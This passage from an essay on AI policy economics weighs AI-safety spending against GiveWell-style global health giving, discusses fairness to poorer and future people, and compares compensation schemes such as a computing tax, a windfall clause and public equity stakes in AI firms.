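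Safety research paid for by rich countries protects poor countries at no cost to them, but delaying AI could hurt them by holding back medicine and growth. The charity evaluator GiveWell says in its *Metrics Report 2025* that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. It also says that most of these deaths are preventable, often with cheap measures such as bed nets and vaccines. These children mainly lack money and delivery, so faster medical research would help them less than the number of deaths suggests.

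Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that transformative AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, if people manage it safely. But Growiec and colleagues point out that in countries behind the frontier, foreign owners may take part of the income from AI and capital. Poor countries therefore have more to gain from AI than rich ones but are less certain to receive those gains.

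### Is safety spending unfair to today's poor?

Money spent on AI safety could instead be used to save lives now. GiveWell estimated in 2020 that $4,500 spent on bed nets in Guinea could save a life. In 2025 it directed $427 million to charities and expected this to save about 86,000 lives, an average of about $5,000 per life. Excluding the money that went to programmes with other aims would lower that figure.

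The $1,000 purchase costs $1 million per expected life saved. That is cheap compared with a value of a statistical life of $10 million, but it is 200 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. If Americans alone paid and the whole world became safer, the cost would fall to about $42,500 per life, which is still more than eight times what those charities need.

Smaller, better-targeted budgets could save as many lives per dollar as the charities. To match their $5,000 per life, a $10 billion budget would have to prevent two million expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, that means cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 4,000, whereas the American cost-benefit test for the same budget required only 1 in 340,000. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to remove a fortieth of it, and nobody has shown that it would. Comparing lives saved also understates the charities'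 benefit, because the children saved by bed nets have more years ahead of them than the average person. Counting future people as Jones does lowers the required cut to about 1 in 12,000.

Growiec considers the charge that rich donors use long-term risks as an excuse not to share their wealth. He replies that extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so even someone who cares only about people alive today, and especially about the poor, should put safety ahead of redistribution if the danger is close and large enough. He leaves out the condition that the money must also reduce the danger. If nobody knows how to lower a risk, its size alone doesn't justify taking money from bed nets.

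He also replies, more persuasively, that governments could take safety money from military budgets or luxury consumption instead of from the poor. If a donor moves $1 billion from GiveWell's charities to AI safety, about 200,000 people, mostly young children, may die as a result. A government that raises the same sum from AI companies puts the cost on people who can easily bear it.

Some donors are increasing their spending on both global health and AI. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion while expanding its work on AI. It also now requires half as much good per dollar from its global health grants. As this lower bar suggests, the $5,000 figure wouldn't hold for a sum as large as $340 billion, because the cheapest opportunities would run out.

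### Taking from the poorer to give to the richer

Another fairness objection is that later generations may be richer than the people paying for AI safety now. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times richer than people today. With η at 1.5, an extra dollar will then do about one-twentieth as much good for them as it does for people today. Anyone who opposes taxing the poor to help the rich should therefore hesitate to make people today pay to benefit people a century from now.

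If future generations will be richer than us, that is a good argument against giving them a little more money. The argument is much weaker when the benefit is survival, which doesn't lose value as people grow richer, and people who never exist can't benefit from the wealth they would have had. Most of the gain in the cost-benefit calculations also goes to people now alive, so the spending isn't mainly a transfer to the future.

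The objection also weakens if only a few people get rich. Suppose 100 people each have an income of 1, and AI raises the total from 100 to 1,000, but one person receives the whole increase. The other 99 are no richer, so giving everyone an extra dollar would be worth 99% as much as it is today. An analyst who applied the growth term to average income, which has risen tenfold, would put the figure at about 3%. Growiec expects something like this by default, because the returns from transformative AI would go to the shareholders of the company that builds it. If wages also fell, most people would be poorer than their parents, and fairness would favour spending more on them.

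### Making compensation real

Some AI companies accept that people who gain from AI should share the proceeds. Jackson and Kanik report that Amodei expects taxes on people like himself and perhaps on AI companies in particular. They also report that OpenAI has suggested relying more on capital taxes. The table gives illustrative sums for three schemes. The first uses the roughly $760 billion that five technology firms were expected to invest in 2026 and treats all of it as spending on computing. The figures for the other two are hypothetical.

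| Scheme | Raised each year | Per American | Per person worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% tax on new computing power | $76 billion | $224 | $9.50 |
| Windfall clause: a firm earning $2 trillion gives away 20% of profit above $1 trillion | $200 billion | $588 | $25 |
| Public ownership of 10% of firms worth $10 trillion that pay out 4% a year | $40 billion | $118 | $5 |

A tax on computing power costs AI firms and their customers money and slows the construction of data centres, which might itself lower the risk. Growiec and colleagues expect it to remain effective for longer than a tax on using AI models, because they think AI software will become abundant and earn a shrinking share of income, while the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce resource. But companies can build data centres abroad, so governments would have to cooperate. They also discuss a plan from the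 AI Futures Project in which governments cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies have to buy the permits before they build, which makes evasion harder.

Equal payments to everyone match losses poorly. Under the tax in the table, a worker who loses $25,000 a year gets $224, the same as an engineer whose pay has doubled. The same $76 billion could fully replace that loss for about three million workers. Jackson and Kanik study such targeted transfers. To keep replaceable workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rate on AI engineers has to rise at first but can fall once the engineers are rich enough. To preserve the workers' *share* of GDP, the rate has to keep rising. These taxes don't reduce output in the model because everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, which is unlikely to hold at high rates.

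A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It costs the company almost nothing today, so it is easier to agree on than a tax, and the money could go to people in any country. But the money would come late. Jackson and Kanik find that when AI first displaces workers, even a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses, so taxing profits alone can't cover those losses until later. If competition keeps profits low, a windfall clause pays nothing, even if many people lose their jobs.

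Public equity stakes pay out from the start and grow with the companies. If the firms in the table became ten times as valuable, each American would receive $1,180 a year instead of $118. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, see such stakes as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will go. Taxpayers bear the cost if the government buys the shares, and existing shareholders do if it requires companies to hand them over. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

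Public ownership could also make safety policy harder. A government that owns a tenth of the AI companies loses money whenever its regulators delay a model, and citizens who receive the dividends may object to the delay. Revenue from permits similarly tempts a government to issue more of them.

None of these schemes can compensate someone who dies while waiting for a cure. A government that slows AI down could instead pay for more existing medicine, which would help people in poor countries far more than a worldwide dividend of $9.50. Spending 1% of the computing tax on programmes that save a life for $5,000 would prevent about 150,000 deaths a year.
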